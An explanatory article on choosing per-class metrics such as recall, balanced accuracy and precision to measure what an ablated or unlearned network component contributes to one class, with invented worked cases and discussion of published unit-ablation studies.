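# Which Per-Class Metrics Can Measure a Component's Contribution to One Behavior

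## The question, the four counts and a worked example

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A per-class metric is a number that summarizes how the program handles one of those labels, for example the share of cat photographs it labels "cat". People mostly use these metrics to compare finished classifiers. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also switch off part of a network, or make the network unlearn a class, and treat the change in one class's score as the contribution of the part they altered.

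Because labels compete for the same inputs, switching off neurons specific to one label can change another label's score. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio network, then testing the network on GTZAN, a collection of music clips in ten genres. Scores for "country" and "pop" went up. The paper's explanation is that the network had relied too heavily on those neurons and had misclassified some clips as a result. The country score probably rose because the network stopped giving some country clips a competing label, so it would be odd to conclude that the neurons play a part in recognizing country music.

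Which metrics can measure what one component contributes to one behavior? A component is any part of a network that researchers can alter on its own: a single unit, a filter, an attention head (one of the parallel blocks that move information around a transformer network), a learned feature, or a set of these. The behavior is how the network handles one class, called the target class. The remaining classes are called the other classes.

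### How a network picks a label

For each input, a classification network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Many networks also convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

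An image gets the target's label exactly when its margin is positive:

margin = logit of the target − highest logit among the other classes

An ablation can push a margin above zero by raising the target's logit or by lowering the logit of whichever rival was ahead. The label is the same either way, because it depends only on the sign of the margin. The rival is often the same class each time, a neighboring class that the network tends to confuse with the target. This class causes most of the problems in the worked example below.

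### Ablation and class unlearning

Ablation means switching a component off and running the network again on the same inputs. Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for the component's output. Zero ablation uses zero, which, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, is an arbitrary value because nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for the component. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, and optimal ablation uses whatever constant reduces the network's overall performance the least. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the reference set and the metric among the choices that affect the outcome but that papers often leave implicit.

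*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses ablation in a typical way. It ablated the neurons one at a time, measured accuracy on a separate test set after each ablation, and treated those whose ablation reduced accuracy most as critical. This measures a neuron's importance for the whole task. Per-class metrics are an attempt to narrow the same inference to one class.

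The inference has a problem that no choice of metric can fix. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 52 were what they call counterweights, which push against the verdict while those neurons are active and push less as the neurons' signal weakens. Ablating a neuron therefore removes its push but also reduces the opposition to it, so the score falls by less than the neuron's own share. They also describe every ablation as a dose, on a scale where +1 is the intact network, 0 is the class signal gone and −1 is the signal reversed. Zero and mean ablation land at different points on that scale for different prompts. With any metric, an ablation can therefore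 measure only a net effect, at a dose nobody has chosen.

Class unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if one class had never been in its training data. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual notation. The forget set holds all the training examples of the target class, and the retain set holds everything else. The gold standard is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise describes the goal as a model with no influence from the forgotten data. The retrained model still has to assign some label to images of the forgotten class. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, practical methods edit the original model instead. Researchers mostly report two output scores for the edited model, forget accuracy on the target class and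 retain accuracy on the rest.

Methods such as *UnAct* (2026), which unlearns a class by weakening selected units, combine the two lines of work. For ResNet-18, an image network, the method ranks channels by their mean activation over the forget images. It does not compare this with their activation on the retained classes, so a channel that is active for every class also ranks high. *UnAct* reports that the top units are strongly class-specific in practice. Still, the ranking has the country-music problem one step earlier, because a number computed for one class may not be specific to that class.

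### From the confusion matrix to four counts

A confusion matrix is a table of counts, with the true classes as rows and the predicted classes as columns. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the number of images of class *i* that the classifier labeled *j*, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. *Visual-Based Analysis of Classification Measures with Applications to Imbalanced Data* (Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues, 2017) uses this layout, but *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (Labatut and Cherifi, 2011) puts the predictions in the rows, so it is worth checking a table's layout before reading it.

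To study one class, researchers merge the other classes into a single "not target". This is the one-vs-rest view, and it leaves four counts:

- True positives (TP): target images with the target's label, the diagonal cell.
- False negatives (FN): target images with any other label, the rest of the target's row.
- False positives (FP): images of other classes with the target's label, the rest of the target's column.
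- True negatives (TN): images of other classes without the target's label, which is everything left over.

A true negative can still be a misclassification. If the target is "cat", a photograph of a wolf that the network labels "fox" is a true negative, because neither its true class nor its label is "cat".

Take a test set of 10 classes with 100 images each, and a network that gives these counts for the target:

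| | Target's label | Any other label | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target images | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Images of other classes | 20 (FP) | 880 (TN) | 900 |
| Column total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test set fixes the row totals, so no ablation can change how many of the images show cats. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) points out that with these totals fixed, the four counts have only two degrees of freedom. TP and FP determine the other two, since FN is 100 − TP and TN is 900 − FP.

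The column totals are not fixed in this way. Each image gets exactly one label, so when one label loses an image, another gains it. If an ablation cuts the number of images with the target's label from 100 to 25, the other nine labels together gain 75. Their scores then rise or fall too, whether or not the component helped recognize those classes.

### The metrics

Each metric in the table reduces the four counts to one number. N is the size of the test set, and the values are percentages calculated from the counts above.

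| Metric | Formula | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0 | share of the target's images that get its label |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 97.8 | share of other classes' images that do not get it |
| One-vs-rest accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 96.0 | share of images on the correct side of "target or not" |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 88.9 | average of the two rates |
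| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80.0 | share of images with the target's label that belong to it |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 80.0 | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

One-vs-rest accuracy is ordinary accuracy computed after merging all the other classes into one. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) recommends this use of accuracy as easy to interpret. It differs from the network's overall accuracy, which is the sum of the whole diagonal divided by N. The four counts do not determine overall accuracy, because they include the wolf labeled "fox" among the true negatives, while overall accuracy counts it as an error.

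Only the formula reliably identifies a metric, because metrics can have several names, and some names are used for more than one metric. Recall is also called sensitivity, true positive rate and class accuracy, and in unlearning it is called forget accuracy. Precision is also called positive predictive value. In *On the Suitability of Numerical Performance Measures for Class Imbalance Problems*, García, Sánchez and Mollineda use "AUC" for the balanced accuracy of a single run, although the abbreviation normally stands for something else. "False positive rate" usually means FP / (FP + TN), which is one minus specificity, but Hand and colleagues list it as another name for FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus precision.

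Some scores are computed from the logits, before a predicted label is assigned. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the effect of an ablation by the drop in the true class's logit, in its margin over the strongest competitor and in its softmax probability. It also reports prediction flips, the share of images whose top label changes, which requires predicted labels but not true ones.

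Another score of this kind, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is based on ranking all the images by some score for the target, such as its logit or its margin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn target image ranks above a randomly drawn image of another class. It equals 1 when every target image ranks above all the others and 0.5 for a random classifier, and it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025, *LxCIM*). AUROC uses no threshold, so it cannot be calculated from the four counts, which describe the network only at a margin of zero.

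### Three things that "contribution" can mean

Suppose a paper reports that a component contributes to the network's handling of cats. This could mean that the component helps the network classify cat photographs correctly. Recall is the natural measure of that, because it is calculated only from cat photographs.

It could also mean that the component makes the network use the label "cat" at all, whether or not the label is correct. The relevant count is then the column total, TP + FP. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) calls this total the class bias and contrasts it with the prevalence, the number of images that belong to the class. In the counts above, both happen to be 100.

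The claim could instead be that the component helps the network tell cats from everything else. This is a claim about discrimination, which is how well the scores separate target images from other images, regardless of the threshold.

A network can do well on some of these and badly on others. One that answers "cat" to every photograph gets all the cats right and uses the label as often as possible, but distinguishes nothing. Adding a constant to the target's logit on every image raises every margin by the same amount, so the ranking of images by margin doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. But margins that were just below zero rise above it, both for target images and for others, so recall and the number of false positives both go up. This is output bias, a uniform shift for or against a label that doesn't change the ability to tell the classes apart. A large enough negative constant reduces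 recall to zero without changing the ranking.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a similar case. It compares editing a whole model with editing only its classifier, the final layer that turns internal features into logits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, further training on only the retained classes left forget accuracy at around half when it altered the whole model, with a very wide spread between runs. When it altered only the classifier, forget accuracy was 0.00, the same as for a model retrained from scratch. The earlier layers had not changed, so they kept any features that set the forgotten class apart. Editing the classifier therefore removed the class in the recall sense of "contribution" but may have left it nearly untouched in the discrimination sense.

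### Two tests for a metric

A metric that is to measure a component's contribution to the target has to pass two tests.

**The movement test.** The metric must move when the contribution to the target changes.

**The stillness test.** The metric must stay still when only other classes change.

Neither test is much use alone. A metric that always equals 7 never changes when it shouldn't, but it measures nothing. The share of images whose label changes responds whenever the target class loses images to another label, but it responds just as readily when labels change from wolf to fox and neither is the target. The tests also depend on what "contribution" means. A shift in output bias should change a measure of label use but not a measure of discrimination.

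Earlier work has also checked metrics by making a known change and working out how the metric responds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for scores that rate how well a concept, such as "dog", describes what a neuron responds to. The paper deletes concept labels from some inputs at random, or adds surplus ones, and uses algebra to derive how each score changes. One score is a form of recall: the share of the neuron's active inputs that carry the concept. Surplus labels can never lower it, so it would never penalize a description that is far too broad.

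### What leaves a metric unchanged

Sokolova and Lapalme (2009) used the same idea in *A systematic analysis of performance measures for classification tasks*, which sorted metrics by invariance, that is, by which changes to a confusion matrix leave a metric's value the same. According to Hand and colleagues, that analysis covered 24 measures and eight kinds of change. García and colleagues later applied five such changes to 13 metrics, and four of the five alter one count and keep the other three. Recall does not depend on FP or TN, specificity does not depend on TP or FN, and precision does not depend on FN or TN. Accuracy and balanced accuracy depend on all four counts, but both keep their value if the positive and negative classes swap roles, which exchanges TP with TN and FN with FP. Brogueira and Figueiredo prove that accuracy depends only on the total number of correct and incorrect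 answers, whichever class they come from, and that any other metric with this property carries the same information.

A metric used to measure a component's contribution must stay the same under some changes to the matrix, as the stillness test requires. García and colleagues hold that a robust measure should in general detect any change, which is reasonable for choosing between classifiers but wrong for measuring a contribution. Hand and colleagues' position fits better here. They treat leaving out part of the matrix as a property of a metric, which may or may not be a fault depending on the aim. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* proves that some of the properties people want from a metric cannot hold together, so no metric is best for every purpose.

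These results do not carry over directly to ablation. Lovell, Capra and colleagues note in *Never mind the metrics* (2022) that the analysis by Sokolova and Lapalme compares confusion matrices with different totals. Raising FN without changing TP requires adding target images to the test set, which an ablation can't do. On a fixed test set, FN rises only if TP falls. So although precision has no FN in its formula, target images that the network stops recognizing still affect it by lowering TP.

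It is more useful to ask which *pairs* of changes cancel out. Start from the counts 80/20/20/880. Let *x* be the net number of target images that gain the target's label after an ablation, and *y* the net number of other images that gain it, with losses as negative numbers. Each metric keeps its value under the following condition:

| Metric | Unchanged when |
|---|---|
| Recall | x = 0, whatever y is |
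| Specificity | y = 0, whatever x is |
| One-vs-rest accuracy | y = x |
| Balanced accuracy | y = 9x |
| F1 | y = 1.5x |
| Precision | y = x/4 |

The 9 is the ratio of other images to target images in the test set. The condition for precision follows from the starting ratio of 20 false positives to 80 true positives, and the condition for F1 also depends on the starting counts, so both would be different for another network. For every metric in the table, some combination of changes leaves it unchanged.

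Some of these metrics also depend on the make-up of the test set, which an ablation doesn't change. Including every target image twice changes the counts to 160/40/20/880. Recall, specificity and balanced accuracy stay at 80.0, 97.8 and 88.9, but precision rises from 80.0 to 88.9 and one-vs-rest accuracy falls from 96.0 to 94.5, even though the network is the same. The effect can be severe when the target is rare. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector with recall and specificity both at 99 percent. When one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91 percent of its alarms are false. Each class in a balanced test set of a thousand classes also makes up one image in a thousand.

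### The worked example

The network with counts 80/20/20/880 is the baseline, and five invented ablations of it are the test cases. Because the numbers are invented, we know the cause in each case, which is never true of a real ablation.

In case A, the component supplies features that indicate the target class, and removing it lowers the target's logit on images that show those features. The network stops assigning the target label to 60 target images and to 15 images of other classes that it used to mistake for the target, presumably because those 15 show some of the same features.

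*Case B: the component supplied evidence for a neighboring class.* The target's logit is unchanged on every image, but the neighbor's logit falls on the neighbor's own images, and the model gives 60 more of them the target's label.

*Case C: the neighbor's score drops on every input.* The target's logit again does not change, but the neighbor no longer has the top score on inputs where it led narrowly. The model now also assigns the target's label to 12 target images it had assigned to the neighbor and to 55 images of other classes, mainly the neighbor's.

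*Case D: output bias toward the target.* The ablation adds a constant to the target's logit on every image. The model then assigns the target label to 18 more target images and 162 more non-target images.

*Case E: output bias against the target.* The constant is negative and so large that the target never wins.

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 80 | 20 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 0 |
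| FN | 20 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| FP | 20 | 5 | 80 | 75 | 182 | 0 |
| TN | 880 | 895 | 820 | 825 | 718 | 900 |
| Images with the target's label | 100 | 25 | 160 | 167 | 280 | 0 |
| Recall | 80.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| Specificity | 97.8 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| One-vs-rest accuracy | 96.0 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 81.6 | 90.0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.9 | 59.7 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 50.0 |
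| Precision | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 55.1 | 35.0 | undefined |
| F1 | 80.0 | 32.0 | 61.5 | 68.9 | 51.6 | 0.0 |

Case A is for the movement test, and cases B and C are for the stillness test. Cases D and E separate the meanings of "contribution" because they change how often the network uses the label without changing how well it discriminates.

In case B, the ablation makes the network worse at separating the neighbor from the target. A ranking by margin would show this, because the margins of the neighbor's images rise, but a ranking by the target's logit alone would not. Whether B counts as a change "only in other classes" therefore depends a little on how we define the behavior. Here we define it by the target's own logit, so if the ablation leaves that logit unchanged on every image, the component contributed nothing to the target.

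The value in case E is missing because the network gave no image the target's label, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero. Hand and colleagues warn that ratios like this can crash software or, worse, produce misleading values that nobody notices. Filling in 0 would imply that every use of the label was wrong, when the network never used it.

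## Overall accuracy, one-vs-rest accuracy and balanced accuracy

Overall accuracy is the simplest score to report after an ablation, but it is a poor measure of any one class. If all *K* classes have the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, so each class's recall has a weight of 1/*K*. In a test with 1,000 classes, an ablation that reduces the target's recall from 80 percent to zero lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points if nothing else changes. Lowering every class's recall by 0.08 percentage points would have the same effect.

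One-vs-rest accuracy dilutes the target class's results as much as overall accuracy does, although it looks more suitable because it scores only whether each image is correctly classified as target or non-target. The target's score also drops when images from a neighboring class are misclassified as the target.

### The dilution formula

Suppose each of the *K* classes has *n* test images. Write *R* for the target's recall and *F* for the false positive rate (one minus specificity). The network then has *nR* true positives and (*K* − 1)*n*(1 − *F*) true negatives. Dividing their sum by the *Kn* images in the test set gives

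one-vs-rest accuracy = R/K + (K − 1)(1 − F)/K

and so, after an ablation,

change in accuracy = (change in R)/K − ((K − 1)/K) × (change in F)

With ten classes, a 60-point fall in recall moves the score by 6 points. With 365 classes, it moves the score by 0.16 points.

A network that never predicts the target class has *R* = 0 and *F* = 0, and its one-vs-rest accuracy is 1 − 1/*K*, which is 90 percent with ten classes, 99.7 percent with 365 and 99.9 percent with 1,000. Losing the class altogether can even raise this accuracy, because it removes the false positives along with the true positives. This happens whenever fewer than half of the images the network assigns to the target class belong to it, which will be true of many classes in a network that gets about half of its images right. For those classes, an ablation that wipes out the label would make the component look harmful to the class.

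The formula splits the change in each of the five worked cases into two parts, in percentage points:

| Case | Part due to recall | Part due to false positives | Total change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evidence for the target removed | −6.0 | +1.5 | −4.5 | 91.5 |
| B: evidence for a neighbor removed | 0.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 90.0 |
| C: neighbor's score lowered everywhere | +1.2 | −5.5 | −4.3 | 91.7 |
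| D: bias toward the target | +1.8 | −16.2 | −14.4 | 81.6 |
| E: bias against the target | −8.0 | +2.0 | −6.0 | 90.0 |

Cases B and E both end at 90.0, although the network labels target images exactly as before in B and never recognizes one in E. Ranking the five components by the drop in this score would also put B's component, which supplies no evidence for the target, above A's, which supplies most of it. A larger test set wouldn't separate B from E, because their scores are equal even when the rates are exact.

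Overall accuracy can't distinguish case A from case B either. If the network labeled the neighbor's 60 images in case B correctly before, it loses 60 correct answers in both cases, and overall accuracy falls by the same amount whether those images belong to the target class or the neighbor.

### The dispute over selective units

The best-known argument about single units in image networks turned largely on this arithmetic. It began with class selectivity, the degree to which a unit is more active for one class than for the rest. Many researchers had taken highly selective units as a key to how networks work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. Their selectivity index is

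selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most and μrest is its mean activity across all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the test loss, which is the average penalty over all test images and grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability.

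A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may actually harm a network, and that methods for understanding networks through such units may be misleading.

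In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated this kind of experiment but also recorded accuracy for each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Unit 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

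The two results are consistent when converted to image counts. The validation set had 200 images per class, 73,000 in all. The network correctly classified about 46 fewer youth hostel images and 30 fewer bedroom images, while the 0.2-point drop in overall accuracy corresponds to a net loss of about 146 correct classifications. Allowing for rounding, these two classes account for roughly half of an overall drop that seems negligible.

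Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing each one separately lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did *more* damage to the worst-affected class.

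The largest of 365 class drops is noisy, and picking the largest exaggerates the effect. But chance alone can't explain which class lost most, because the same paper trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the attributes of the removed unit. Trained on three copies of the network, the classifier was right for 38 to 39 percent of the units in two other copies, with 365 possible answers. Removing groups of units had larger effects. A class lost 28 points on average when the five units that mattered most to it were removed, and more than 40 when ten were removed, while removing random units changed almost nothing.

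Overall accuracy can rank a unit with small effects on many classes above one with a large effect on a single class. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 2 points in every class, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy by 15 points in only one class, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, so the first unit ranks higher. With 365 classes, the 23-point loss for "youth hostel" lowers overall accuracy by as much as a 0.06-point loss in every class. Selective units are by definition the ones most active for a single class, so comparing units by overall accuracy is biased against them.

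Dilution explains only part of what Morcos and colleagues found. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so overall accuracy dilutes a drop in one class only tenfold, and removing a unit that was indispensable to one class should still have lowered overall accuracy by several points. Redundancy is a likelier explanation there. If several units carry the same evidence, removing any one of them does little harm to accuracy, either on one class or overall.

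Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made this point against single-unit ablation in general. They also objected that ablation measures only the effect of removing a unit from a trained network, so it can't establish whether the network had to learn selective units. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that penalizes or rewards selectivity. When they penalized it in ResNet-18, trained on a 200-class version of ImageNet, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

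Overall accuracy is a reasonable score for that experiment because the intervention acts on the whole network. A gain of 2.03 points over 200 classes is 406 points of recall summed across classes, far more than one or two classes could contribute. But the experiment addresses a different question from Zhou's. It trains a different network to have few selective units, and that network's accuracy doesn't measure how much unit 115 contributes to recognizing bedrooms in AlexNet.

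Leavitt and Morcos gave a second reason why Zhou's overall figures barely moved, which is that gains in some classes can cancel losses in others. This happened with the country and pop scores in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*. For the bed unit, dilution is enough to explain the small change. Zhou and colleagues describe the gains they saw as slight, and a few large losses averaged over 365 classes produce only a small overall loss.

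The argument continued after 2020, mostly with pooled scores. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggested, based on the training experiments, that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues asked why selective units appear at all if networks can do without them. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and, at different points in training, removed channels either in order of selectivity or at random. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing selective channels did more damage in the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later, but random removal did more damage than selective removal at every stage. In the last part of the network, removing selective channels did more damage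 than random removal throughout training.

That last result is consistent with Zhou's, since Zhou's bed unit came from the last convolutional layer. The score was again overall accuracy, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so Ranadive and colleagues could see that the selective channels mattered but not which classes they affected.

*Update Selective Parameters* (2024), a paper on machine unlearning, cites work by Meyes and colleagues that found three kinds of unit: those important to most classes, those important only to particular classes, and those important to none. With hundreds of classes, overall accuracy separates the first kind from the other two but barely separates the second from the third, which is the distinction a study of a single class needs.

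Other researchers now measure how ablation affects accuracy for each class. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* switched off units selective for faces, scenes and other categories and measured the drop in accuracy for each category. A second test in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* removed 22 neurons that respond to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell for those two emotions and fluctuated only a little for the others, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* says the 2018 papers used different proxies for importance, and warns that its own three measures are not interchangeable either. On that reading, neither side was wrong, because selectivity predicts little about a unit's importance to the whole task but a good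 deal about its importance to one class.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, so the target's images carry half the weight however many other classes there are. A balanced one-vs-rest probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal features, gets the same weighting from a test set in which half the images show the target. After an ablation,

change in balanced accuracy = (change in R)/2 − (change in F)/2

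No *K* appears in this formula. The number of classes still has an effect, because it limits how large *F* can get. Suppose the network uses the target's label *m* times as often as the target occurs. The target has *n* images, so *mn* images carry its label, and *nR* of them are correct. The rest are false positives, spread over the (*K* − 1)*n* images of other classes:

F = (m − R)/(K − 1)

In the worked example, the label is used as often as the class occurs, so *m* = 1 and *F* = 0.2/9, or 2.2 percent. With 365 classes, *m* = 1 and a recall of 60 percent, *F* is 0.11 percent. Even if the network used the label ten times too often, *F* would be only 2.6 percent. So with many classes

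balanced accuracy ≈ (1 + R)/2

unless the network over-predicts the target on a large scale. In the example with ten times too many labels, the approximation is off by 1.3 points.

Balanced accuracy is easy to misread. A network with zero recall for the class still scores 50 percent, and any fall in recall lowers the score by only half as much. Under this approximation, a balanced accuracy of 64 percent corresponds to a recall of 28 percent, not the roughly two in three that the score might suggest.

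Balanced accuracy separates the worked cases much better than one-vs-rest accuracy does. It falls by 29.2 points in case A and 3.3 in case B, so the component that supplies the target's evidence ranks well above the one that supplies the neighbor's. With 365 classes of 100 images each, the 60 extra false positives of case B would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.08 points, so it practically passes the stillness test for that kind of harm.

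Balanced accuracy does not pass for case C, where it rises by 2.9 points only because the neighbor's score has dropped. With 365 classes it would rise by 5.9 points, because the same 55 extra false positives would barely offset the gain in recall. Adding classes therefore makes the metric less sensitive to false positives but more sensitive to changes in recall caused by a competing class.

In case D, recall rises by 18 points and specificity falls by 18, so balanced accuracy stays at exactly 88.9. Someone who saw only this number would conclude that the ablation did nothing, although the network now assigns the target's label to 280 images instead of 100.

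Balanced accuracy doesn't reliably stay the same when only bias changes, which would be desirable in a measure of discrimination. It is unchanged in case D only because the invented counts happen to cancel, and it drops to 50.0 in case E, which is also a pure shift in bias. Balanced accuracy measures discrimination at one threshold, and a shift in bias moves the network to a different threshold.

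### Removing the ski-resort units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used balanced accuracy to test whether a few units account for a network's handling of one class. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the same 365 kinds of scene that Zhou's team had used. It classified 53.3 percent of the validation images correctly. They zero-ablated units in its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, without retraining the network.

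For each class, they removed each unit individually and ranked the units by the effect on that class's balanced accuracy. They ranked the units on training images, then used separate validation images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so that units that ranked high by luck would not inflate the result. For "ski resort", the top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

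Removing these four units lowered the ski-resort score from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent, where chance is 50. Overall accuracy fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Results were similar for the other classes. A class scored 53.0 percent on average without its own top 20 units.

The approximation from the last section turns these scores into recalls. Recall equals twice the balanced accuracy minus specificity. The last column assumes that the "yes or no" decision depended on whether "ski resort" was the network's top label, and that specificity was close to 100 percent:

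| Units removed | Ski-resort balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 | 62.8 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given | 28.0 |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 | 7.0 |

The assumption about specificity is safe for these three rows. The validation set had 100 images per class, 36,500 in all. The intact network misclassified about 17,000 of them, an average of 47 per label. Even if it had wrongly labeled ten times that average as "ski resort", specificity would still be 98.7 percent, and the recall in the first row would be 64.1 instead of 62.8. Removing the 20 units hardly changed the total number of errors, and there is no reason to expect that it made the network use the ski-resort label more.

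On this reading, the effect is much larger than it first appears from the published scores. Four of the 512 units account for more than half of the recall, and 20 account for nearly all of it.

It is less clear how specific the damage was to ski resorts. Bau and colleagues describe accuracy over all classes as hardly affected, but dilution applies here too. The loss of about 56 points of ski-resort recall lowers overall accuracy by 0.15 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so over three quarters of the lost correct answers belonged to other classes. That remaining loss could be spread evenly, at a negligible half a point or so per class, or it could be 40 points from each of five classes. The concentrated pattern is quite possible, because the data set has other scenes with snow and mountains, and Bau and colleagues conclude that each unit is important to a particular set of classes.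 Neither overall accuracy nor balanced accuracy for one class can distinguish the two patterns, but a list of the recall changes for the ten worst-hit classes would.

### Keeping only twenty units

The reverse test kept the 20 most important units and removed the other 492. The ski-resort score fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7 percent, while overall accuracy fell to 2.1 percent. For the average class, keeping only its own top 20 units lowered the score by 3.6 points. Together, the two tests support the conclusion in *What is the Role of a Neuron?* (2020), a summary published with the code, that removing 20 units can destroy the network's ability to detect a class, while keeping only those 20 can leave accuracy on the class "mostly intact".

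The assumption about specificity is no longer safe here. A balanced accuracy of 77.7 percent means only that recall and specificity add up to 155.4 percent. Specificity could be 100 percent and recall 55.4 percent, in which case the network still recognizes most of the ski resorts it recognized before and hardly ever uses the label for anything else. At the other extreme, recall could be 100 percent and specificity 55.4 percent. The network would then give the ski-resort label to every ski resort and to about 16,200 of the 36,400 other images, and only 0.6 percent of the images with that label would show a ski resort.

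Overall accuracy doesn't rule out either extreme. At 2.1 percent accuracy, the network labels about 770 images correctly and 35,700 incorrectly. If the errors were spread evenly over the labels, around 100 images would be wrongly labeled "ski resort" and specificity would stay near 100 percent. But a network with most of its units missing may well put a large part of its errors under a few labels.

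There are arguments for both. The 20 surviving units support the ski-resort label, and Bau and colleagues found that a class's important units are mostly positively correlated with that class. With the evidence for competing labels gone, a little snow or a few trees might be enough for the network to predict "ski resort". On the other hand, the surviving units probably respond weakly to a photograph of a kitchen, and the network may then predict whichever class its later layers produce by default when they receive almost no input, which could be any of the 365.

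Milder over-prediction would be even harder to see. Suppose the stripped-down network labeled every image in five other snowy classes as a ski resort. Those 500 false positives would lower specificity by only 1.4 points and balanced accuracy by 0.7, even though the network could no longer tell ski resorts from these similar scenes, which is the hard part of the task. The drop is small because specificity is an average over all 364 other classes, most of which are easy to tell from a ski resort.

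Accuracy also depends on the rule that turns the network's 365 scores into a yes or a no. The main text calls the test a "balanced two-way classification problem" but does not state this rule. The simplest rule is to count an image as "yes" when "ski resort" is the top label, and the recalls above are based on it. Another is to set a threshold on the ski-resort score. Elsewhere, the paper applies a threshold to a single unit, counting an image as an airplane whenever unit 150's peak activation exceeds 23.4, which gives a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent on ImageNet.

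The intact network's 81.4 percent fits the top-label rule better than a tuned threshold. A classifier scores higher on a balanced test if it answers "yes" far more often than once in 365 images, because the extra false positives lower the score so little. A threshold tuned for this test would therefore probably have produced a higher score. If the researchers retuned the threshold after each ablation, the 77.7 percent would be evidence about discrimination, because retuning would undo any uniform shift in the ski-resort score. Under the top-label rule, the 77.7 percent reflects both discrimination and bias.

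Either way, the score is well above 50 percent, so the 20 units carry information that separates ski resorts from the average other scene. But a score of 77.7 percent can't establish that the network still handles the class nearly as it did before. Readers could have checked that if the paper had reported recall and specificity separately, or just the number of false positives.

### Informedness

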